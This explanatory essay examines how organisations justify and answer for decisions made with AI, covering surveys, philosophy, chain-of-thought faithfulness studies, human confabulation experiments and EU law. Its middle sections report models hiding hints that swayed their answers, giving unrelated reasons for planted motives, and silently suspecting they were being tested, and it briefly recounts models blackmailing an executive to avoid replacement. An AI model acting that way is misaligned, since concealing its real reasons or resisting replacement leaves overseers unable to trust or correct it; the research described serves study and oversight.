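# Justifying decisions and surprising others when organisations decide with AI

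## What does it mean to justify a decision, to answer for it, and to surprise?

Organisational decision-making is the process by which a firm, an investor or a public body commits to one course of action and gives up others. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, aided by statistics and software. Since large language models (AI systems that learn from text and can write it) came into general use in late 2022, managers have turned to AI for forecasts, recommendations and whole draft decisions, and they let it make some routine decisions by itself. The term "AI-assisted decision" covers all of these cases.

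Two claims recur about what is left for people when organisations decide with AI. The first is that people can give reasons for a choice and answer for it. Simon Rost, the chief marketing officer of GE Healthcare, makes this claim in Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), where he says that accountability requires a responsible human leader to make the final call. The second is that people can choose what nobody expected. The strategy scholar Teppo Felin holds that AI recombines patterns from the past, whereas strategy requires reasoning towards a future unlike the past. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the essay that opens a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, presents that view alongside several more hopeful ones. Both claims use everyday words that have several meanings.

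### Reasons, and answering for them

Consider a company that makes kitchen appliances. Its toasters earn a steady profit, but the chief executive closes the toaster line so that the factory can make coffee machines, and 120 people lose their jobs.

An explanation is an account of what caused the decision, and it can be true without reflecting very well on anyone involved. Perhaps a sales model forecast thin margins from 2028, the finance director put that forecast at the front of the board papers, and the chief executive, who had never liked the toasters, was easily persuaded.

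To justify a decision is to give the people it affects reasons that show it is right, or at least permissible. Those people differ in what reasons they will accept. A better return on the factory may satisfy a shareholder, while a dismissed worker may still ask why a profitable line had to close.

Accountability means having to answer for a decision and being liable to face consequences if the answer is inadequate. Whether a person or body is accountable does not depend on how good the reasons for the decision are. A consultant may have written the best case for closure and still owe the workers no answer. The chief executive owes the board an answer even if she has no good one, and the board can dismiss her.

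Stated reasons are faithful when they match what produced the decision. If the chief executive tells the staff that the forecast settled the matter, when her dislike of toasters did, her stated reason is unfaithful but may still be a sound justification. Capgemini's brief lists a clearer example, CantDecide.AI, a start-up's tool that picks one of the user's options at random and then supplies arguments for and against it. However good those arguments are, they can't be faithful reasons for the choice, because a random draw produced it.

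Organisations do not always need reasons of either kind. *Can AI Do Strategy?* argues that performance is mandatory but explanation is sometimes optional, and that the demand for explanation often comes from auditors, regulators and others in governance who must be able to hold somebody responsible. Executives seem to feel that demand. In Capgemini Research Institute's survey, 69% named difficulty in explaining AI-influenced decisions as a concern, second only to legal and security risks at 71%. "Explaining" could mean saying what the system did or defending the result, so it is unclear which of these worried them.

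Economists also distinguish prediction from judgment. Prediction means estimating what will happen, and judgment means deciding how much each outcome matters. Suppose every forecast shows that the company would earn $3 million a year more from coffee machines than from toasters, but that switching would eliminate those 120 jobs. The gain is $25,000 a year for each job lost. A board that accepts every forecast will still keep making toasters if it values keeping a job at more than that, and will close the line if it values it at less. Much of the work of justifying a decision is defending this judgment, because people who agree on what will happen may still disagree about who owes what to whom. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes a division of labour for the simplest strategic tasks in which AI produces the forecasts and people decide which of them matter. The formal model in *AI as Strategist*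 (Gans, 2025) rests on a similar presumption, that AI excels where data are rich but struggles to be credible where judgment counts.

### Measuring surprise

Surprise depends on who is watching. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, supplies a measure. If an observer gave a move the probability *p* before it happened, the move carries

surprise = −log₂(*p*) bits.

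When the company closes its toaster line, rivals who thought there was a 1 in 16 chance of this receive 4 bits of information. A parts supplier who had noticed shrinking orders and thought the chance was 1 in 2 receives 1 bit. The chief executive, who had already decided, receives none. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and the bits from successive moves add up. If the rivals then think there is a 1 in 4 chance that the company will also sell the factory, and it does, they receive 2 more bits, for a total of 6.

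The measure is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. An investigator has to collect them before the event, because people who know the outcome tend to overstate how well they predicted it. The result also depends on how the investigator describes the move. "Closes a product line this year" is more likely than "closes the toaster line in March", so the same act yields more bits under the more detailed description. Comparisons make sense only between moves described in equal detail.

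The formula does not take a decision's value into account. If a company chose one of 16 options at random, with equal chances, an observer who knew this would get 4 bits from any result, whether it was to enter Brazil or to double every price. Setting fire to the factory would carry far more bits than closing it, because observers would consider it much less likely.

It helps to distinguish unpredictable, non-obvious and disruptive choices. A choice is unpredictable if observers could not have given it a high probability, which a random draw easily achieves. A non-obvious choice is a good one that competent people would not readily have found, though they can see its merit once shown it. A disruptive choice breaks with established practice and, if it works, changes what others do. (Business writers often use "disruption" more narrowly, after Clayton Christensen, for cheap newcomers that start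 at the bottom of a market and work upwards.) Disruption need not surprise anyone. A carmaker can announce ten years ahead that it will give up petrol engines and still force its suppliers and competitors to change course.

The two supposed human advantages, justifying decisions and surprising rivals, can conflict. A justification appeals to evidence and standards that its audience shares, and rivals often share them too. If public sales figures would convince any competent analyst that the toaster line should close, they will also convince a rival's analyst, who might put the chance of closure at 80%. The closure would then carry about 0.3 bits of surprise. The problem is greater for more novel decisions. *Can AI Do Strategy?* has a scale of strategic reasoning, topped by choices that rest on a new theory of how a business could work, such as Sam Walton's Walmart and Steve Jobs's Macintosh.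 Most of the data that would test such a theory do not exist until the firm has paid for the launch, so it has little evidence to show a sceptical board beforehand.

A firm also cannot keep its reasons to itself. Fortune's *Playing the Surprise Move* (2019) argues that employees and investors must understand the logic of a decision before they will help carry it out, and that a bare probability from a machine will not persuade them. But persuading more people also means that more people can anticipate the firm's move.

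This tendency has exceptions. A company may know something its rivals do not, such as a supplier's coming price rise, and can then justify a surprising closure to its board in private. It may also weigh outcomes in an unusual way and say so openly. And a non-obvious choice is hard to find but easier to defend once found. The people a company answers to also differ from those it surprises. Deloitte reports that the Singaporean bank DBS requires its use of AI and data to be purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable. A bank can meet all four standards with its staff and customers and still surprise a competitor.

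### Three forms of assistance

AI can enter a decision as advice, as a draft for approval, or by delegation.

When AI gives advice, it supplies a forecast, a critique or a recommendation, and a person makes the choice. The American investment firm General Atlantic has given an AI called Ada a non-voting seat on its five-person investment committee. Ada still gives advice, because a committee seat or a place on the organisation chart does not change the form of assistance. According to Capgemini's brief, Ada analyses 45 years of deal data, and its verdicts match the committee's 80–90% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the committee rejects proposals. If it rejected 85% of them, a system that rejected every proposal would match it 85% of the time.

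With a draft for approval, AI prepares the decision, for instance a complete closure plan with dates, redundancies and a letter to retailers, and a person approves, amends or rejects it. The person can put a draft into effect just by signing it, whereas advice has no effect unless someone takes it up.

With delegation, AI chooses within limits that people have set. The appliance company might let a system drop any colour of toaster that sells fewer than 500 units a year, and find out afterwards which colours it dropped.

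*Can AI Do Strategy?* classifies similar uses of AI by career stage. An AI "analyst" gathers and summarises information, and an "associate" generates options and arguments within a frame that people define. Both roles are advisory, unless the associate delivers a finished proposal. A "unit manager" carries out recurring decisions, such as price changes, under explicit constraints, which is delegation. A "CEO", the top tier, proposes or enacts mergers, changes of business model or entry into new markets. The essay predicts that delegation will spread first where people can score the results, cap the losses and assign responsibility. Changing a price is close to a verifiable task, one whose result people can check reliably and soon. They can't check the decision to close the toaster line this way, because its effects take years to appear and nobody ever sees what the toasters would have earned.

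### How common AI is in organisational decisions in 2026

Surveys give very different answers, largely because they ask different questions. The most independent evidence is in *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), who worked with central banks and surveyed executives who were not paid to take part. The other publishers have a commercial interest in AI. Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey advise companies on it, and IBM sells AI systems. McKinsey published *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), and IBM's research arm, the IBM Institute for Business Value, produced *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026).

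| Source | Who answered | What the figure refers to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, November 2025 to January 2026 | Personal use of AI in a typical working week | None 28%; up to 1 hour 41%; 1 to 5 hours 24%; more than 5 hours 7% |
| Capgemini Research Institute | 500 top executives, August to September 2025 | Using AI tools "to support or inform strategic, C-level decision-making" | Actively 17%; selectively 42%; experimenting 31% |
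| Deloitte | Executives, in its 2026 Global Human Capital Trends research | "regularly use AI to support their decisions" | 60% |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | 2,000 chief executives, February to April 2026 | Share of operational decisions that AI makes "without human intervention" | 25% |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | The same chief executives | Comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input | 64% |
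| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels, May to June 2026 | Their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Those of them who use AI in their own work | AI helps them make better decisions | 50% |

The US Census Bureau's business survey shows how much the wording of a question can affect measured AI use. In October 2025, 10% of firms said they used AI in "the production of goods and services". *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) records that the Bureau asked about "any business function" instead from November, and Yotzov and colleagues note that the figure had reached 18% by December. Under the old wording it had risen by 4 percentage points in a year, so most of the jump probably came from the new question. Summaries can also change what a figure means. A Deloitte press release said that 60% "use AI in decision-making",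 but the figure was for those who regularly use AI to support their decisions.

Deloitte's 60% is close to the sum of two Capgemini groups: the 17% who were "active" users, for whom AI was standard practice at several stages, and the 42% who were "selective" users, who used it only in isolated decisions. Capgemini's definition of a strategic decision includes leaving a market, so closing a product line would come close to qualifying. On that reading, about one top executive in six routinely used AI in decisions of this size in the autumn of 2025. Only 7% said they used it actively in all group meetings.

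Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, for any purpose. The average in the British part of the panel had risen from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year, so the overall figure is probably higher now. Records of actual use also suggest that executives use AI relatively little. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, analysed ChatGPT Enterprise data up to March 2026. Executives sent fewer messages than other active users in the same firm, while early-career workers sent eight or nine more a week than the average user. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues warn that message counts are a poor guide to importance, and one question about closing a factory may matter more than a hundred about the wording of emails. The pattern also suggests that AI may reach many executives second-hand, in papers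 that junior staff wrote with its help.

IBM's 25% is the only figure in the table for delegation, and it deserves caution because it is based on what chief executives believe and depends on what counts as a decision. A pricing system, for example, can make thousands in a day. IBM's examples are price updates, inventory allocation, the rerouting of shipments and automatic repairs to computer systems. The same chief executives expect the share to reach 48% by 2030, but their forecasts have been too optimistic before. In 2024 nearly half expected AI investment to be driving mainly growth by 2026, but in 2026 only 10% said it was. In Capgemini's survey, just 1% of executives thought AI could make certain strategic decisions autonomously within one to three years.

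## Can an AI give the real reasons for its decision, and can people?

The chief executive closed the toaster line because she disliked toasters, but told the staff she had done it because of a forecast. The forecast was a sound reason, but not her real one. Philosophers disagree about whether giving such a reason is a fault. Their disagreement matters for AI because it can supply sound reasons for almost any decision on request.

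### Does a justified decision need an explanation?

Philosophers of action distinguish motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who fears he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood so that the transfusion service will test him. His wish to know whether he has the disease fully explains why he gave blood, but it doesn't justify doing so, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

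Babic and colleagues argue that explaining an algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for justifying its decisions. It is not sufficient because people can see exactly how a rule works and lose trust in it for that reason. For example, a simple, published rule for allocating donor organs might weigh every accepted factor properly but also cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Explanation is not necessary either, since doctors prescribe paracetamol on the strength of trials and long use, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Similarly, an appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without asking whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor was privately inclined to believe the police.

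On this view, people are owed a moral defence of the result or of the process behind it. Suppose Tom, who is Black, is 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. The first 50 places have all gone to White patients in their fifties in poor health, and the rest to Black patients in their twenties in good health. No explanation of how the software works would make Tom's place acceptable. It might be acceptable if a fair lottery had produced it, although Babic and colleagues doubt that a lottery is the right way to allocate organs in ordinary times.

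They also doubt that the usual explanation tools explain anything. One of these, LIME, takes a single decision, such as a refused loan, and fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around that case:

score near this applicant ≈ *a* + *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × debt + …

The tool then reports the weights *w* as the reasons for the refusal. But a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following it elsewhere, so the next applicant gets different weights. The weights describe the line, so the applicant still does not know how the model decided to refuse the loan.

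*The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (Ferreira and Monteiro, 2021) defended an earlier view that anyone who has to justify a decision needs the AI's own explanation. Its example was CheXplain, a tool that reads chest X-rays and marks the areas the AI used. Even with this tool, doctors often wanted normative reasons based on information from outside the image, such as how common a diagnosis is.

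Babic and colleagues acknowledge an exception to the appeal-court comparison in a footnote, where they say that evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant. The exception seems wider than they allow. A bribe matters partly because a judge who sells one verdict, even a legally correct one, may later sell one that the law doesn't support. The motive can affect later decisions, which the justification for the first verdict doesn't cover. Babic and colleagues accept that people ask about each other's motives for this reason, but argue that machines have no readily discernible motives and are only useful or not useful.

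### Is accuracy enough?

Some philosophers do not require a moral defence of each result and hold that an organisation may use an opaque system, even where mistakes could do serious harm, if it is reliable enough. Buijsman (2026) sets out three versions of this view in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long used treatments nobody could explain, and that preferring explainable but less accurate tools would leave some diseases undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose if a reliable process produced it. Their idea of reliability includes expert knowledge, so a system that predicted criminality from faces would not count as reliable, however well it scored. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that investigators can detect discrimination from the pattern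 of outcomes, without examining how the system works.

Buijsman's reply also appeals to outcomes. An accurate AI does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually decides whether to follow it. In a 2023 experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those without help were right 55.5% of the time. Those who saw the output of an AI that was right 86% of the time did no better, at 53.9%, because they usually kept their first answer when the AI disagreed. Organisations also need stated reasons so that they can correct their mistakes. A refused applicant who accepts every fact in the file may still dispute the reasoning, but only if someone has stated it.

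Buijsman concedes that the reply has limits. Current explanation tools have done little to improve people's decisions, and the argument from outcomes fails if an opaque system still gives better results in practice. Buijsman proposes keeping the AI's output at a distance from the final decision. One system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to run next, so the doctor can explain the diagnosis entirely from test results. A health insurer lets AI approve clear claims and sends the rest to staff who see no AI verdict, so a person can explain every refusal.

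A process's accuracy is a weak justification for a strategic decision, because showing that a process is reliable takes many scored results. An insurer can collect these from thousands of claims, but a company closing its toaster line has no such record and has to rely on reasons. If it plans to consult the same AI about the next closure, it also has an interest in knowing whether the reasons the AI gave were the ones that produced its recommendation.

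### Planting a reason and looking for it

Language models can at least state reasons in words. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, write a "chain of thought" that reads like a record of how they reached the answer. Researchers test whether this record is faithful by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

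In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models biased prompts and found that the models' explanations left out the bias that had affected their answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in exam questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions.

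Each model first answers a question without a hint. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor favours option C. The hint counts as influential only if the model changes its answer and changes it to C. The faithfulness rate is then

influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

The five hints that Young put into words changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Young used two tests of whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the stricter test, another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. In the looser test, any telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", counted as acknowledgment, and a panel of three AI judges assessed only the remaining cases.

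| Hint | Acknowledged, stricter measure | Acknowledged, looser measure |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
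| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

In the professor's row, the rate depends heavily on the definition. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge found that they presented the opinion as a reason for their answer in little more than half of the cases. Rates on this stricter measure also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate.

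These rates are well above those of 2025, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. Young retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier test, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

The two hints the models acknowledged least are the ones an organisation is most likely to supply by accident. A board paper may mention that the chief executive favours closing the toaster line, or include the AI's own recommendation from last quarter. If either leads the AI to recommend closure, its reasoning may well mention only margins and factory space.

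Most managers will read the final answer and skip the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young infers that the models suppress what they have recognised. That may be too strong, since the prompt asked them only to select one of four options, and a short answer to an exam question normally leaves out the working.

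A second experiment avoids this difficulty by asking for the reason directly. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in more than 99% of the scientist lists. The researchers then inserted a reason for leaving him out into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were plausible (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name) and others were extreme (the model hated humans). Across 50 such questions, the planted reasons cut the expected item's appearances to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the type of reason, so the chain of thought does affect the answer.

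Hao and colleagues then asked each model why it had left the item out. The models acknowledged an extreme reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases and a plausible one in 14.2% to 70.9%. Otherwise they tended to give a respectable but unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The paper is inconsistent about whether models were also asked this when their lists still contained the item. If they were, the rates for DeepSeek-R1, which often kept the item, are too low. The result for Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, would hardly change because it nearly always dropped the item. It acknowledged extreme reasons only 1% of the time.

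### Reading the activity inside the model

If a model's words are unreliable, investigators can try to examine its computation instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it turns them back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate activations into sentences. One copy of the model reads an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild an activation must contain much of its information.

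The method has uncovered things that models did not write down. In tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the translations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and had an auditor look for the motive. The auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the translations and in less than 3% with other tools. This is only limited evidence against the claim that machines have no discernible motives, because the auditor failed in most attempts even with the translations.

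The translations can themselves be unfaithful. They sometimes include details that were never in the text, and false statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than those about a document. The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, according to the technical paper on the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and seek other evidence before they trust a finding.

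In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was putting nearer-term safety work ahead of its old aim of fully explaining how models work internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that translating models' internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tests of older models' written reasoning may therefore overstate how transparent the newest models are.

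### The same test on people

Psychologists had run much the same test on people decades earlier. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, so position had influenced them. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it.

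Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices, and instead work out what would plausibly have caused such a choice. In related experiments, people who had only heard the situation described guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. On this account, self-reports can be correct, but mainly when the real cause is obvious.

Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that position may have affected people's choice of stockings only indirectly. If people looked from left to right and the last pair seemed slightly better to them, "it seemed softer" was their real reason, even though it was mistaken.

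Choice-blindness experiments are harder to dismiss, because the stated reasons concern a choice the person never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. In some trials they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed at once in 13% of the switched trials, or about 26% on a generous count that included later suspicions. In the rest, people explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as specific and as confident as those for their real choices.

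In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) studied opinions that are somewhat closer to a board decision than a snap judgment of a face is. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with moral principles and statements about current issues, secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements, and asked the participants to discuss their answers. About 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first marked.

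The tasks differ too much to rank people and machines by these percentages, but Young's sixth hint, like the stocking survey, relied on position. It moved the wrong answer to the first position, which changed the models' answer in only 186 of nearly 6,000 runs, about 3%. The models had exam questions to reason about, whereas the shoppers had only four identical pairs to choose from.

The experiments point to a practical difference between checking an AI's reasons and checking a person's. An investigator can put the same question to the same model twice, with and without the chief executive's opinion in the file, and see whether the recommendation changes. Nobody can run this test on the chief executive, who would remember the first time. An organisation can therefore check some of an AI's reasons by experiment instead of depending on the AI's own account. To check people's reasons, it has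 to rely on emails, minutes and patterns across past decisions.

### How readers rate an AI's justifications

Readers who judge justifications on their merits already think well of those written by AI. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024), 299 American adults compared moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness.

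Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) set a harder comparison in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*. They had Americans rate GPT-4o's advice against that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on dilemmas from his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. The readers rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Far stronger models have since replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the gap has probably not narrowed. But these readers had nothing at stake, and a dismissed toaster worker might judge the same advice quite differently, especially on learning that a machine wrote it.

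Babic and colleagues would not accept such ratings as proof that AI can justify decisions. They think people should not hand moral justification to machines, at least for now, because facts about the world do not settle which values to adopt. An AI can learn what most people believe is right, but most people have sometimes been wrong, as many were about slavery. High ratings show only that readers approve. The argument is insufficient, however, because people have no instrument for detecting moral facts either, as Babic and colleagues point out. Appiah, too, has to argue from principles and cases, and his readers have to judge the argument.

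### What people can still add

The ability to give persuasive reasons no longer sets people apart from AI, and people's reports of their own motives are too unreliable to be much of an advantage. But a person can still accept a reason as a commitment. Suppose the chief executive says that she closed the toaster line because a 5% margin was too low. If the coffee machines later earn 4%, the board can ask why they should stay, and it can dismiss her if she has no answer. Even if her real motive was a dislike of toasters, she has cause to act on the margin in future because she gave it as her reason in public.

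An AI's stated reason does not create such an obligation by itself. Given a different prompt, the AI may argue equally well for keeping the toasters, and the supplier may replace the model before the firm sells any coffee machines. The reason becomes binding only when a person or a firm adopts it and accepts the consequences.

People are inconsistent too, as the participants who argued against their own moral views showed. A chief executive may sincerely misremember why she closed the line, and defend her new account with as much conviction as the old one. Her commitment is therefore worth most when the company wrote down her reasons at the time and someone has the power to hold her to them.

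## Who answers for a decision that an AI made?

A board can hold its chief executive accountable for her reasons because it can penalise her. Suppose she had instead let an AI system decide whether to close the toaster line, and the coffee machines then lost money. The board could ask the system why it made that choice, and would probably get a fluent answer. If the answer was poor, the board could dismiss only the people who had put the system in charge.

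### What an AI has to lose

*Computer says no* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) studies decision software at work. It follows earlier research in treating accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a board, court or regulator, that can demand answers from the actor.

An AI system can answer a forum's questions, but it faces no consequences if its answers are inadequate, because it has no salary, career or standing to lose. An employee who decides badly can lose pay, their job or the respect of colleagues, and knows this before deciding.

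A firm can switch the system off, and its supplier can retrain it. Retraining changes the system's behaviour, but it is closer to repair than to punishment, and it gives nothing to the people the decision harmed. Threats can also affect a model's behaviour, but not usefully. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, some models that learned they would be replaced tried to blackmail the fictional executive responsible.

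The obstacle to holding an AI liable is that it owns no money, not that it lacks feelings. A company has no feelings either, but a court can fine it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the EU did not take up the idea. A law could give an AI its own fund for paying damages, but the person or firm that put the money in would bear the loss, and victims would bear any damage the fund could not cover.

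This is the main argument for keeping accountability with people, and advice to boards often repeats its conclusion. AICD's *Decision-making in the age of AI* (2026), a sponsored article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, says that management still owns decisions and boards oversee how managers make them. Adensamer and colleagues add that a manager can usually delegate a task, but not accountability for it. On this view, a manager who hands a decision to an AI must still answer for it. But the argument shows only that someone other than the AI must answer, and organisations have often picked the wrong person.

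### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

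One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed, and the tank they used as a guide stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

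Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided they had no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

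Office work can create the same mismatch. Adensamer and colleagues point out that staff who use decision software rarely choose it and may only partly understand it. Their employers still hold them responsible for the decisions and often expect them to decide faster than before. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that an official in an American public body may be present when an AI-assisted decision goes out, and be responsible for it on paper, without being in a position to judge it.

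The law often makes people answer for things they did not control, which limits the objection. An employer must usually pay for the harm its staff do at work, even if it supervised them carefully. This seems fair because the employer chose the staff, profits from their work and can afford to compensate the victim. A firm that installs an AI system is in much the same position, but a claims clerk who must use it is not. Elish's argument is therefore a reason not to blame the clerk, but it does not weaken the case for holding the firm and its senior managers to account.

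### European rules on reasons and review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

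The restriction covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm might try to avoid it by having an employee pass on an automated result. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked the agency about her score, and the agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation that staff almost always follow might count as an automated decision, although the ruling does not settle how much reliance is enough.

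The second ruling, Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), came in February 2025 and concerned what the person may find out. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because an algorithm rated her a poor credit risk. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recounts that the credit-rating firm refused to explain the rating, citing trade secrets among other defences. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles behind her actual result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

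This is a right to an explanation, but the firm does not have to show that its criteria are fair. BEUC argues that the explanation must still give people enough information to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it.

Article 22 and both rulings still stood in late 2026, but the EU is revising the GDPR. In 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that a firm may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Member governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

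The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, workforce management, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance among the uses in this category. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which covers human oversight, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these duties would address much of Elish's objection if firms treated them as more than a formality.

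Article 86 gives people adversely affected by a high-risk system's output the right to ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, examines what it adds to the GDPR. Its main addition is probably that it applies to decisions a person made on the AI's advice, which the GDPR's Article 22 doesn't cover.

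In July 2026 the EU postponed some of these rules, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
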